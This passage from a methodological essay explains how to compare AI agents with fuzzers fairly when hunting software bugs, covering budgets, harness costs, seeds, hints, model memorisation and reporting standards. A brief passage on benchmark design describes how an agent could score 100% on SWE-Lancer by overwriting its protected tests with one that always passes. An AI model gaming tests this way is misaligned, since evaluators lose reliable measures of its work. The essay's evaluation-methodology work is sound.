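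The number of accepted bugs also doesn't show what share of all the bugs a tool found, because nobody knows the total. The overlap between two tools' findings allows a rough estimate of the total, using capture–recapture, a method ecologists use to count animals. If Groß's 25% overlap is a share of all the distinct vulnerabilities in the final count, Fuzzilli's 37 and BigSleep's 45 have about 16 in common, making 66 distinct ones. BigSleep therefore found 16 of Fuzzilli's 37, or 43%. If it also found 43% of all the vulnerabilities, its 45 imply a total of about 104, and the two tools together missed about 38.

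With an overlap of 60%, the same calculation gives 31 vulnerabilities in common, 51 distinct ones and an estimated total of about 54, so the tools would have missed only three. The 60% comes from a different set of bugs, so this only illustrates how sensitive the estimated total is to the overlap.

The method also assumes that the two tools find bugs independently. If some bugs are easy for both tools, the estimate is too low. If developers fix bugs before the second tool can find them, the overlap shrinks and the estimate is too high. The estimate excludes bugs that neither tool can detect, such as logic errors that never trigger an oracle.

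## What else must be equal besides the harness?

When an agent with its own harness beats a fuzzer on the reference harness, the harness is only one possible explanation. The agent may have had a larger budget or better starting inputs, someone may have told it where to look, or its model's training data may have included information about the bugs.

### Equal time, equal money or equal hardware

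A fuzzer needs a lot of processor time, which is cheap. An agent spends most of its budget on a language model and tends to finish early. *Patch-to-PoC* (2026) tests an agent on reproducing 100 known Linux kernel bugs from the patches that fixed them. In the better of two configurations, all 56 successful runs finished within 34 minutes. A second attempt at every bug brought the total to 63, and further attempts at the remaining bugs added only one.

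Fuzzers can take much longer to produce results than the kernel agent did. When Klees and colleagues ran AFL on the image converter `gif2png`, the median run had found no crashes after 13 hours but 40 after 20. The two tasks are different, but they show how a time limit can decide which tool wins. A one-hour limit would not have changed the kernel agent's result, but it would have left the median AFL run with no crashes.

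CRSBench gave both systems the same machine, which leaves out the remote computers that run the agent's model. An equal budget would include their cost, and it would buy a fuzzer a great deal of computing. Zhang, Park and colleagues ran parallel fuzzers on the AI Cyber Challenge harnesses that they knew could reach a bug. In three runs totalling 8,906 processor-hours, the fuzzers found 34 of the 63 known bugs. Those hours would cost about $356 at an assumed price of four cents each.

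In the invented example below, three systems search the record library, and a different one wins under each rule. Running one agent for an hour costs $20, the same as 500 processor-hours of fuzzing.

| Bugs found under each rule | Plain fuzzer | One agent | Twenty agents in parallel |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One hour on a 16-core machine, unlimited model spending | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| $20, unlimited time | 5 | 6 | 4 |
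| One 16-core machine for a day, no outside services | 5 | 2 | 2 |

The twenty agents win when both sides get equal time because they spend $400. With an equal budget, each agent gets a dollar, and most run out of money before they find anything. Under the last rule, the fuzzer wins because the agents have to use a small model that runs slowly on the local machine.

The AI Cyber Challenge had a similar reversal. Team Atlanta won, followed by Trail of Bits and Theori. Zhang, Park and colleagues name the same three teams as the leaders in points per dollar spent, but apparently in the opposite order.

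Even two uses of the same model can differ far more in speed than in cost. *From Documentation to Zero-day Vulnerabilities* (2026) compares PDFuzzer, which uses a model to build a test generator for PDF readers, with having the model write every test. Writing every test cost 1.3 to 2.1 times as much as PDFuzzer, depending on the model. But each test took a minute or more to write, while PDFuzzer's generator produced about three or more a second.

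Researchers usually choose running times by convention. In *Evaluating Feedback-Driven Black-Box Processes via Stochastic Modeling and Simulation*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose a criterion instead. They consider a run long enough when the share of the fuzzer's executions that trigger a bug is close to the value it would approach in an endless run. The criterion assumes that the fuzzer's rules stay fixed, so it doesn't suit an agent that rewrites its tools as it learns.

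A simpler remedy is to run the fuzzer twice, once for as long as the agent ran and once for as long as the agent's total bill would pay for. If the agent wins both times, a larger budget is unlikely to be the reason.

### Who pays for the harness?

The reported cost of running an agent often leaves out work that other people did earlier. In *Revelio*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a system in which a cheap model reads every source file and suggests possible memory errors, and a stronger model tries to write an input that triggers each of the most promising ones. They ran it on seven projects that OSS-Fuzz had been fuzzing for five to eight years. It found 19 new vulnerabilities at about $16 each, with a median cost of $42 and a median time of 65 minutes per project.

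That price covers only model fees. Revelio confirmed its findings through harnesses that came with the projects, so there was no cost for writing them. The price also leaves out the time the researchers spent checking every finding by hand before reporting it.

The $16 also isn't comparable with the roughly $10 per bug calculated from the parallel fuzzers' $356. Those fuzzers were searching for planted bugs that nobody had looked for before, while Revelio was searching for bugs that years of fuzzing had missed.

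Model fees for a new harness can be low. Sheng and colleagues spent about $300 on harnesses for 115 groups of target code, or $2.60 per group, and another $500 on rerunning seed generation for four projects. A fair total also includes failed attempts. Lyu and colleagues' screening procedure rejected 20,737 harnesses in five rounds of generation for 20 libraries. These fees leave out an engineer's time to check the result, which may be the largest expense.

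Whether a harness saves money depends on how often the project uses it. Suppose a harness for the record library costs $60 to write and check, and fuzzing each new release with it costs $4. Having an agent audit the code without a new harness costs $17 per release, which is about the model cost per trial for the agent in CRSBench.

| Releases tested | Harness and fuzzer, total cost | Agent audits, total cost |
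|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | $64 | $17 |
| 4 | $76 | $68 |
| 5 | $80 | $85 |
| 10 | $100 | $170 |

After *n* releases, the harness has cost 60 + 4*n* dollars and the audits 17*n*. The harness is cheaper from the fifth release, when *n* first exceeds 60/13, or about 4.6. If the library changed so much that it needed a new $60 harness every four releases, the harnesses would never become cheaper than the audits. That is probably rare, since Görz and colleagues found that coverage from existing harnesses stays fairly stable.

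This calculation ignores any difference in the bugs found. If each audit finds three real bugs and each fuzzing run finds one, then after ten releases the audits have cost $5.67 per bug and the harness $10.

If the project already has a harness, fuzzing is cheaper from the first release, at $4 against $17 for the agent. An evaluation that treats a supplied harness as free therefore applies to projects that already have one. For a project without one, the fuzzer's cost should include the $60 for the harness. An evaluation can report both figures.

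### Seeds that contain years of fuzzing

A fuzzer's corpus contains inputs saved from earlier runs. Suppose that three years ago a run on the record parser happened to produce a sealed record with a correct checksum, or a developer contributed one. Every later run has started with that record, so a new fuzzer that inherits the corpus gets past the checksum immediately. Its 24-hour result then depends heavily on work done over the previous three years.

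Inherited seeds can even include an input that triggers the bug. After fixing a bug, developers may add the input that triggered it to their tests or corpus. If a benchmark later puts the bug back and starts the fuzzer from those files, the fuzzer will trigger the bug as soon as it replays them.

An inherited corpus can be a handicap on an unmodified current release, because little new code is easy to reach from its inputs. Schloegel and colleagues note that FuzzBench's developers advise against starting from a saturated corpus, to which fuzzers can add almost nothing, because the fuzzers are then hard to tell apart.

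The effect of seeds varies greatly between programs. When Klees and colleagues ran AFL on FFmpeg, it found around 100 crashing inputs from one valid video and fewer than five from another. On `cxxfilt`, which decodes C++ function names, AFL did about as well starting from an empty file (a median of 540.5 crashing inputs) as from 16 random characters (572.5).

Seeds also affect which fuzzer performs best. *Fuzzing* (2022), a study of how benchmark properties influence results, finds that the seeds' origin, size and initial coverage all change how fuzzers rank by coverage. *ISC4DGF* (2024) reports that fuzzers triggered the target bugs in the Magma benchmark faster from Magma's own seeds than from random ones.

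Poor seeds may also make fuzzers look worse against agents, especially on Java. Zhang, Park and colleagues ran parallel fuzzers, which found 30 of the 40 bugs in C projects but only 4 of the 23 in Java. They attribute the Java result partly to the lower quality of OSS-Fuzz's default Java seeds, and also to Java's complex input formats and the many bugs that cause timeouts or exhaust memory.

An agent with access to a project's files may find seeds there even if the evaluator provides none. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that had to trigger a bug in code that reads MNG image files. While searching the source tree, it found a test file, `input.mng`, and used what it had learned to construct an image. The first attempt failed, but after the agent added a null byte, AddressSanitizer reported an overflow. A fuzzer starting from an empty file would have had to discover the whole format.

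The remedy is to give both systems the same starting files, including any samples that the agent could find in the source tree. The 2022 study recommends repeating the comparison with several corpora, from empty to saturated. This doesn't really conflict with FuzzBench's advice, because a saturated corpus is a poor choice for the only test but is what the maintainer of a long-fuzzed project has. If an agent's lead disappears when the fuzzer gets a few valid files, the lead was due to the seeds.

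### Information about the bug

CyberGym can show how much it helps an agent to know about a bug in advance, because it has four levels that differ only in what the agent receives:

| Level | What the agent receives |
|---:|---|
| 0 | The source code from before the fix |
| 1 | Also a short description of the bug |
| 2 | Also the stack trace from a known crash |
| 3 | Also the fix and the corrected source code |

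Wang and colleagues ran OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in the agent scaffold OpenHands. It reproduced 3.5% of the bugs at level 0 and about 9.4% at level 1, so adding a description with a median length of 24 words almost tripled the success rate. The rate was higher still at levels 2 and 3.

These scores are from 2025 and are long out of date. *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026) examines one run in which the agent's final input crashed the vulnerable program on 1,435 tasks. The gap between levels may also have changed.

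At level 1, the agent gets a description of the bug that a fuzzer can't use, so comparing the two means comparing a search for a known bug with a search for any bug. Level 1 does reflect the work of someone investigating a bug report. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) calls it the most realistic level because a developer with a report often has to work out the triggering input.

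Smaller hints also affect the results. In the kernel study, the agent succeeded more often when the message accompanying each patch gave more detail. The better configuration reproduced 6 of 13 bugs when the message mentioned no problem, 44 of 79 when it mentioned one, and 6 of 8 when it gave steps for triggering it. The first and last groups are small, but the other configuration showed the same pattern.

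In 32 of the 48 scored challenges in the AI Cyber Challenge, competing systems received a list of recent code changes and had to find bugs in them. Zhang, Park and colleagues found that the systems solved 22 bugs that the parallel fuzzers had missed, 15 of them in these challenges. The researchers credit the language models' ability to use the changes as a hint. Two teams also ran directed fuzzers, but in these challenges they found no bugs that teams without directed fuzzers had missed.

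The same hint may help one system more than another. To save money in a test on 100 CyberGym projects, Hou and colleagues told Revelio and three coding agents which file contained the known bug. Revelio found 175 vulnerabilities in all, and the best coding agent found 55. The researchers argue that Revelio would find the known bug in this test if and only if a full scan would have found it.

That may be too optimistic, because a full scan would also produce suggestions from every other file, and the right one might not be among the limited number tried. But the hint probably helped the coding agents more, since Revelio reads every file anyway, while a coding agent without the hint might never open the right file.

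An evaluator can deal with this inequality by running the agent with and without the hint. The evaluator can also give some hints to a fuzzer, such as a location to a directed fuzzer or keywords from the description in a dictionary. Source access has no equivalent for a plain fuzzer, so it has to count as part of the agent's method. It is therefore important that the source contains no accidental clues.

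### Has the model read about the bug?

Benchmarks of known bugs usually use public ones. Hazimeh and colleagues, for example, built Magma from previously reported bugs. The agent's model may have been trained on the bug report, the fix or even a working exploit. Anything it memorized would help the agent but not the fuzzer.

One way to measure the effect is to compare a model's success on bugs published before and after its training data ends. The differences have mostly been small:

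| Study and model or configuration | Older bugs | Newer bugs |
|---|---:|---:|
| Wang and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.9% of 1,419 | 12.5% of 88 |
| Wang and colleagues, GPT-4.1 | 9.7% of 1,365 | 5.6% of 142 |
| Wang and colleagues, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 7.7% of 1,394 | 8.0% of 113 |
| *Patch-to-PoC*, better configuration | 58.6% of 58 | 52.4% of 42 |
| *Patch-to-PoC*, other configuration | 48.3% of 58 | 45.2% of 42 |
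| Li and colleagues, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 70.7% of 58 | 69.0% of 42 |

None of the differences that the first two studies tested was statistically significant, but the tests could easily have missed a real effect. In the better *Patch-to-PoC* configuration, the 95% confidence interval runs from a 14-point advantage on the newer bugs to a 26-point advantage on the older ones. Both kernel studies took their bugs from KernelCTF, Google's reward programme for kernel exploits, and split them into groups of the same sizes. They probably used the same 100 bugs, so the study by Li and colleagues adds less evidence than a study of different bugs would.

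Another approach is to disguise the bug. *CheckerBench* (2026) asks agents to write programs that detect a described type of vulnerability. On 100 tasks, it replaced identifying names with others that kept the meaning. Claude Opus 4.8 could then name the exact public vulnerability in 1% of cases, down from 10%, but its success rate fell by only three percentage points, and DeepSeek V4 Pro's fell by two. Recognising a bug seems to have helped only a little, though writing a detector is a different task from crashing a program.

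*Learned or Memorized?* (Djiré, 2026) also found little sign of memorisation when eight open models worked on CVEFixes, a widely used collection of vulnerability fixes. But memorisation can raise scores. *RustMizan* (2026) deliberately trained open models on its own benchmark data for ten passes, and all three models it reports on then got higher detection scores. That is much heavier exposure than a model would normally get from a bug report in its training data.

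Inflation of a few points would not erase the agent's threefold lead in CRSBench, but it could easily erase PBFuzz's two-bug lead on Magma's harnesses.

### Three ways to limit prior knowledge

An evaluator can plant new bugs that are not in any model's training data, as the AI Cyber Challenge did. But planted bugs can be unrealistic in ways that favour either side. Schloegel and colleagues warn that tools for inserting bugs automatically often produce shallow bugs that suit fuzzers, and that researchers no longer recommend these tools. Bugs written by hand can favour agents, as the Jenkins back door did. According to Zhang, Park and colleagues, some back doors in the challenge's final contained a "flag" string like those used in hacking contests.

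Planted bugs also stop being new once they are public. The challenge's organisers have been releasing its tasks as open source, so later models may have trained on them. *FuzzingBrain V2* (2026) reports that its system found 36 of 40 bugs from the final, while the winner found 29 during the competition. Better engineering may explain the whole gain, but a later system can also use a later model.

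Using only bugs that became public after the model's training avoids the realism problem, but it leaves few bugs to test. *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (2026) had 16 results per setting that met this condition, from just three distinct vulnerabilities. The paper therefore doesn't calculate an overall before-and-after rate, which would have counted the same three bugs repeatedly. Bugs can also stop qualifying, because one that was new to last year's model may be in this year's training data. Zhang, Park and colleagues avoided this in their patching tests by using a model whose training had ended before the competition, which meant testing an older model.

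Cutting off network access stops an agent from looking up the answer during the run. The kernel agent in *Patch-to-PoC* had no internet access, and Li and colleagues checked whether their agent had searched the web or retrieved public exploits. Neither measure affects what the model already remembers. A network ban can prevent an agent from installing ordinary tools. The agent that found `input.mng` had to install a program for viewing the file's bytes, which normally requires a download. An evaluator can install such tools beforehand or allow connections only to a fixed copy of a package library.

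Renaming functions and variables, as in *CheckerBench*, could help check whether the agent is relying on memory. Renaming leaves the program's behaviour unchanged, so it should make almost no difference to a fuzzer. If the agent's score drops sharply on the renamed version, part of its lead probably came from memory, although clear names also help an agent understand code it has never seen. A small drop is weaker evidence against this, because the model may still recognise the code from its structure.

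## What should a report of such a comparison state?

Readers can't tell whether an agent's lead came from its harness, budget or starting files unless the evaluators publish those details. Existing standards for fuzzing papers and agent benchmarks cover many of them, but none of the standards described below addresses a system that changes its own test setup.

### What existing standards cover

Many computer-security and software-engineering conferences offer artifact evaluation, in which independent reviewers examine a paper's code and data and award badges if, for example, the code is public and works. Schloegel and colleagues found that 23% of 289 fuzzing papers had at least one badge. At two conferences, reviewers could also try to reproduce a paper's results, and 16 of the 57 eligible papers passed.

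An artifact badge doesn't guarantee that a paper describes its test setup properly. MemLock had "available" and "reusable" badges, but its paper left out the lowered stack limit. FuzzJIT, a fuzzer for JavaScript engines, had "available" and "functional" badges. Its paper reported 16% to 33% more coverage than Fuzzilli on three engines, but Schloegel and colleagues measured 2% to 12% less. They suspect that the original comparison used an outdated version of Fuzzilli.

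In their guidelines for fuzzing papers, Schloegel and colleagues ask researchers to state exact versions and explain any patches to the target. *My Fuzzer Beats Them All!* (Paaßen, Surminski and colleagues, 2021) provides SENF, a framework for the statistics of repeated fuzzing runs. Both are meant for researchers who choose a harness and then run fuzzers on it, and neither has a rule for a system that may write a different harness in every trial.

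Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) propose a checklist for agent benchmarks in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*. It says designers should freeze the environment when they release a benchmark and keep the agent away from the correct answers. SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming tasks, did not meet the second requirement. It kept its tests in a password-protected ZIP archive, but an agent could overwrite the contents without the password. An agent could therefore score 100% without solving any tasks by replacing the tests with one that always passes.

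The rule about freezing the environment is harder to apply to fuzzing, because an agent that writes a harness changes the environment, and evaluators may want to test how well it does that. The checklist has no item covering the changes an agent may make or the changes it made. It mentions fuzzing only as a way to grade agent-written code. *Automating ML for Science* (2026), a benchmark that follows the checklist, at least protects the scoring. A separate agent computes every score with the standard evaluator, never with code from the agent under test, and another agent inspects each run for attempts to game the evaluation.

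Several proposals from 2026 concern the agent scaffold. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) propose that every benchmark submission include a "Harness Card". They use "harness" to mean the scaffold, so the card describes features such as its tools, memory, retry rules and permissions. They tested three models with three scaffolds on 100 programming tasks. Changing the scaffold moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 percentage points, while changing the model moved it by only 2.5 to 5. The models' ranking also depended on the scaffold, although part of that may be noise, because each combination was run only twice and the smallest gap between models, half a point, is one attempt in 200.

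*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) has a six-part reporting standard that also covers costs, network access and repeated trials. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) adds the exact versions of the environment and tasks. Published papers fall well short of such lists. In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) scored eight agent benchmark papers for disclosure, and the average was 0.38 out of 1. None of the eight gave the cost of running the model or identified the exact software image the agent worked in. One person did all the scoring, so the average is rough, but these two findings depend little on the scorer's judgement.

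Evaluators also tend to leave out failed runs. *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) examined 50 popular code repositories for training and evaluating agents and found that none reported the number of failed or skipped runs alongside the main score. The paper also rescored saved outputs under different rules. On MLE-Bench, a set of machine-learning tasks, the pass rate was 34.2% under one definition of success and 13.3% under another. The paper recommends publishing the full run records, the scoring rule and a list of what the score leaves out.

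An evaluator could follow all of this advice and still not mention a new fuzz harness. A description of the scaffold would show that the agent could write and compile C code, but not that it had written a harness for `rec_feed`.

### What to add

The scheme below combines the existing advice with items that comparisons between agents and fuzzers need. Anything marked "Inferred" is based on problems in the studies of agents and fuzzers, not on a published standard.

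| Item | What to state | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Whether the comparison concerns search on one harness, crashes on a fixed judge, or real bugs found by a whole system | Inferred, though Zhu and colleagues ask for the capability under test |
| Permissions | The fixed parts of the setup and the parts the agent could change | Le and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues for tools and permissions; otherwise inferred |
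| Actual changes | What the agent changed in each trial | Inferred |
| Harnesses | Every harness, with its differences from the original | Schloegel and colleagues for versions and patches; otherwise inferred |
| Effect of the changes | The agent's results with and without them | Inferred from a rule by Le and colleagues about other kinds of help |
| Control | The fuzzer's results on the agent's harnesses | Inferred |
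| Replay | The share of findings that crash the reference harness | Inferred |
| Validation | How the evaluators checked the other findings, and how many they rejected or could not settle | Schloegel and colleagues for the sorting of crashes; otherwise inferred |
| Costs | Model fees, machine time, harness writing, failed attempts and human review | Moghadasi and Ghaderi for the cost of the run; otherwise inferred |
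| Starting conditions | Seeds, hints, and access to source code and the network | Schloegel and colleagues; Le and colleagues |
| Model and scaffold | Exact versions and the dates of the runs | Moghadasi and Ghaderi |
| Trials | Their number, any failures or exclusions, and the uncertainty of the results | Schloegel and colleagues; Masters and colleagues |

A report should list the agent's permissions separately from the changes it made, because an agent may not use every permission. For example, Claude Code may or may not have run a fuzzer in CRSBench. An evaluator can check this automatically by saving the agent's commands and comparing its files with the originals after each trial.

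The released harnesses should include discarded ones, with the reason each was discarded. *Towards Reliable LLM-Driven Fuzz Testing* (2025) suggests measuring how many generated harnesses compile, how many of those run without failing, and how well they follow the library's rules. A strict filter can change the results. In *Investigating Metamorphic Fuzz Oracle Enhancement via Large Language Models* (2026), language models add new checks to existing harnesses. The researchers discard a modified harness if it crashes in more than 0.01% of executions or reaches less than a tenth of the original's coverage.

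That rule makes sense for altered copies of a working harness, but it could exclude the most useful new harnesses. For example, a harness for `rec_feed` might expose an easy bug once in every thousand runs, ten times the permitted rate. A harness for one small function might never reach a tenth of the original's coverage.

Run records are especially useful when readers might dispute what counts as a bug. If the evaluators publish every crashing input with its harness, a reader who disagrees with their test of validity can apply another one. The replay share gives a quick indication of how much the total depends on that test. If all the findings crash the reference harness, an unusual test can't have inflated the total, but if only a quarter do, the total depends mainly on the evaluators' other checks.

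Small differences in the information an agent receives can have large effects. Le and colleagues ran one agent with and without instructions for building and testing each project. For C and C++, the agent's patches stopped the known crash in 92% of 25 cases with the instructions and in 72% without them. In Go, where the build commands are standard, the instructions made little difference, but the rate rose from 69% to 95% when the prompt included the short program that triggered the bug. These percentages come from single runs, so differences of a few points would mean little, but these gaps are 20 and 26 points.

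Le and colleagues advise evaluators who give an agent extra help to also publish results without that help. Access to the reference harness can help too. PBFuzz's agent, for example, read one to work out how to select the parser's options. A report should therefore state whether the agent could read the harness or only run it.

The scaffold can also do things its users don't know about. Le and colleagues noticed that Claude Code sometimes took far longer than the commands it was running. It was calling a second model for a safety check before each shell command, but their setup did not route requests to that model, so every call waited about two minutes before timing out. In a comparison with a time limit, this fault would have made the agent look slow. *Every Eval Ever* (2026), a shared format for evaluation results, records run time and cost alongside the scaffold and model, which makes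 such problems easier to spot.

A report should state the date of each run because a provider can change the model behind a name. Moghadasi and Ghaderi point out that two papers using the same model name six months apart may have tested different models.

### Repeated trials and unfinished runs

Paaßen and colleagues measured how much the choice of trials and targets affects a ranking of fuzzers. They ran AFL and seven variants or relatives of it on 42 small programs with one known bug each, which took over 280,000 processor-hours. After ten trials, AFL clearly outperformed AFLFast, but after 30 the two were level. Using a random 35 of the 42 programs could also change the ranking substantially. If computing time is short, they recommend shortening the runs before reducing the number of trials, though on their programs runs of less than eight hours could give misleading results.

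SENF treats finding a bug and finding it quickly as separate results. It compares the number of successful trials using Fisher's exact test and reports the odds ratio. It compares speed using the Mann–Whitney U test and an effect size called Â₁₂, the probability that a random trial of one system does better than a random trial of the other, with ties counting as half. An Â₁₂ of 0.5 means no difference, and 0.71 or more is conventionally a large effect.

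A report should give the difference in bugs found, with an interval, as well as Â₁₂, because Â₁₂ doesn't show how much better a system is. If an agent finds five bugs in every trial and a fuzzer finds four, Â₁₂ is 1, the highest possible value, although the difference is only one bug. Schloegel and colleagues recommend at least ten trials and suggest bootstrap methods, which repeatedly resample the measured trials to estimate how much the result could vary. For comparisons of more than two systems, they advise first testing whether there is any difference among them, because many pairwise tests are likely to produce a false positive.

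The average time to find a bug is misleading when some trials never find it. In one chart, Paaßen and colleagues entered 24 hours for such trials. That works for a test that uses only the order of the results, as long as every trial has the same limit, but it makes the average too low because the bug might have taken another week to find. Leaving those trials out is worse, since a fuzzer that found the bug once by luck would look fast.

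A curve showing the share of trials that have found the bug by each hour avoids both problems. If some trials stop early for unrelated reasons, evaluators can estimate the curve with the Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use when patients leave a study. Suppose five agent trials have an eight-hour limit. Three find the bug, after one, two and five hours. A power cut stops another after three hours, and the last is still searching at the end. After two hours, 60% of the trials have not found the bug. At five hours, one of the two trials still running finds it, which halves the estimated share that have not found it to 30%. An estimated 70% of trials would therefore find the bug within the limit.

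This method assumes that the interrupted trial was as likely to succeed as the trials that continued. That is reasonable after a power cut, but not if the agent gave up because it had run out of ideas. In that case, the evaluators should count the trial as a failure for all eight hours, which gives a success rate of 60%. A similar problem arises if an agent uses up its budget, because the budget is part of the system under test.

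### Why new harnesses add variance

When an agent writes new harnesses in each trial, both the harnesses and the fuzzing runs add variation. If evaluators obtain *H* independent sets of harnesses and fuzz each one *R* times, the standard error of the average is

√(σ_h²/*H* + σ_f²/(*HR*)),

where σ_h is the standard deviation between sets of harnesses and σ_f is the standard deviation between runs on one set. More runs on the same harnesses shrink only the second term.

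The measurements by Lyu and colleagues suggest values of about 10% for σ_h and 1.3% for σ_f. With a budget of twenty fuzzing runs, the choice of design makes a large difference:

| Design | Standard error of average coverage |
|---|---:|
| One set of harnesses, twenty runs | 10.0% |
| Five sets, four runs each | 4.5% |
| Twenty sets, one run each | 2.3% |

The standard error would be only 0.3% if calculated from the spread among the twenty runs in the first row. Zhang and colleagues address a similar problem with scaffolds. They recommend a mixed-effects model when the scaffolds in a test are a sample from a larger population. The model estimates how much the results vary across that population. It also suits harnesses that an agent writes from scratch each time.

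The relevant error depends on the question. A maintainer who plans to keep an existing set of harnesses needs to know only how much fuzzing runs vary on that set. A company deciding whether to buy the agent needs the larger error, because it will get a set of harnesses that nobody has tested.

### A specimen report

Suppose evaluators compare an agent with a fuzzer on the record library. All the details and results are invented.

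| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Which system finds more real bugs in the library in 24 hours? |
| Fixed parts | Library version, judge's build, 16-core machine, time limit |
| Parts the agent could change | Harnesses, seeds, private builds, use of fuzzers |
| Actual changes | Two to five new harnesses per trial; a fuzzer in all ten trials; no checksum comparison in the private builds of six trials |
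| Harnesses | All published with their differences from the original, including 11 that did not compile |
| Replay | 6 of the agent's 22 distinct findings crash the reference harness, and a maintainer confirmed all six |
| Validation of the other 16 | The maintainer reviewed reproductions that used only public functions, accepting eight, rejecting six and leaving two undecided |
| Costs | $15 of machine time per trial; $40 in model fees per trial with new harnesses, or $30 without; 24 hours of review |
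| Starting conditions | The same 12 sample files for both systems; source code for the agent; no hints and no network access |
| Model and scaffold | Exact versions of both; all runs between 5 and 18 March |
| Trials | Ten for each result; one agent trial repeated after the model provider had an outage |

The evaluators ran all four combinations of search and harness. In the fuzzer's second set of trials, each trial used the harnesses from a different one of the agent's ten trials. The evaluators applied the same validity test to every finding.

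| Search and harness | Average confirmed bugs per trial | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Fuzzer, reference harness | 4.0 | 3.7–4.3 |
| Fuzzer, agent-written harnesses | 7.8 | 6.7–8.9 |
| Agent, reference harness | 4.9 | 4.5–5.3 |
| Agent, own harnesses | 8.6 | 7.4–9.8 |

The agent may be better at searching even though the intervals in the second and fourth rows overlap heavily. Both rows use the same ten sets of harnesses, so the evaluators can compare the two systems within each set. The agent found more bugs on seven sets and the same number on the other three. Its average lead was 0.8 bugs, with an interval from 0.3 to 1.3. Pairing the results removes most of the variation between harnesses, which would otherwise hide a difference of this size.

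These results would support the headline "On one library, an agent that could write its own harnesses found about twice as many confirmed bugs in a day as a fuzzer using the existing harness, mostly because of the new harnesses." The agent's lead is 4.6 bugs, and giving the agent's harnesses to the fuzzer reduces that lead by 3.8.

These results would not support the claim that an AI agent is twice as good as a fuzzer at finding bugs. On the same harnesses, the agent's lead is only about 10%. That lead doesn't show that reading code works better than mutating inputs, because the agent ran a fuzzer in every trial. A study of one library also can't show which system would do better on other libraries.

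The report should list the two undecided findings next to the total. The agent found 14 confirmed bugs across its ten trials, or 16 if the maintainer accepts both. A reader who trusts only the reference harness would count six bugs.

### A cheaper minimum

In the specimen, comparing the fuzzer on the reference harness with the unrestricted agent costs $700, excluding the review. Running the fuzzer on the agent's harnesses adds $150, and confining the agent to the reference harness adds another $450. If the evaluators can't afford both additions, they should still run the fuzzer on the agent's harnesses, because without those runs the misleading headline would look reasonable.

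A minimal study could therefore skip the confined agent and cost $850. The evaluators would then have no estimate of how well the agent does on the existing harness, so they could not recommend the agent to a maintainer who wants to keep that harness. They should still publish the harnesses, the record of changes and the replay results, which takes little extra work if they save the files during the runs.

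Running five trials instead of ten would halve the cost to $425. Five trials of each system would still be convincing if every trial of one beat every trial of the other, since such a result, in either direction, would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. But five trials could easily miss a difference as small as 0.8 bugs. Each agent trial should still start from scratch and write new harnesses.

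Human review is harder to reduce. Zhu and colleagues recommend sampling when evaluators lack the resources to measure a benchmark's flaws in full, which also works for crashes. If an agent reports 400 distinct findings, a maintainer could check a random 50. If 30 are real, the evaluators could estimate that roughly 47% to 73% of all the findings are real, or about 190 to 290 bugs. The sample has to be random because checking the most promising crashes first would make the agent look more accurate than it is.

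If a system is too expensive to run more than once, the evaluators can publish the confirmed bugs and the harnesses as a case study. One trial can prove that the system found a particular bug, but gives almost no information about how often it would find that bug again.
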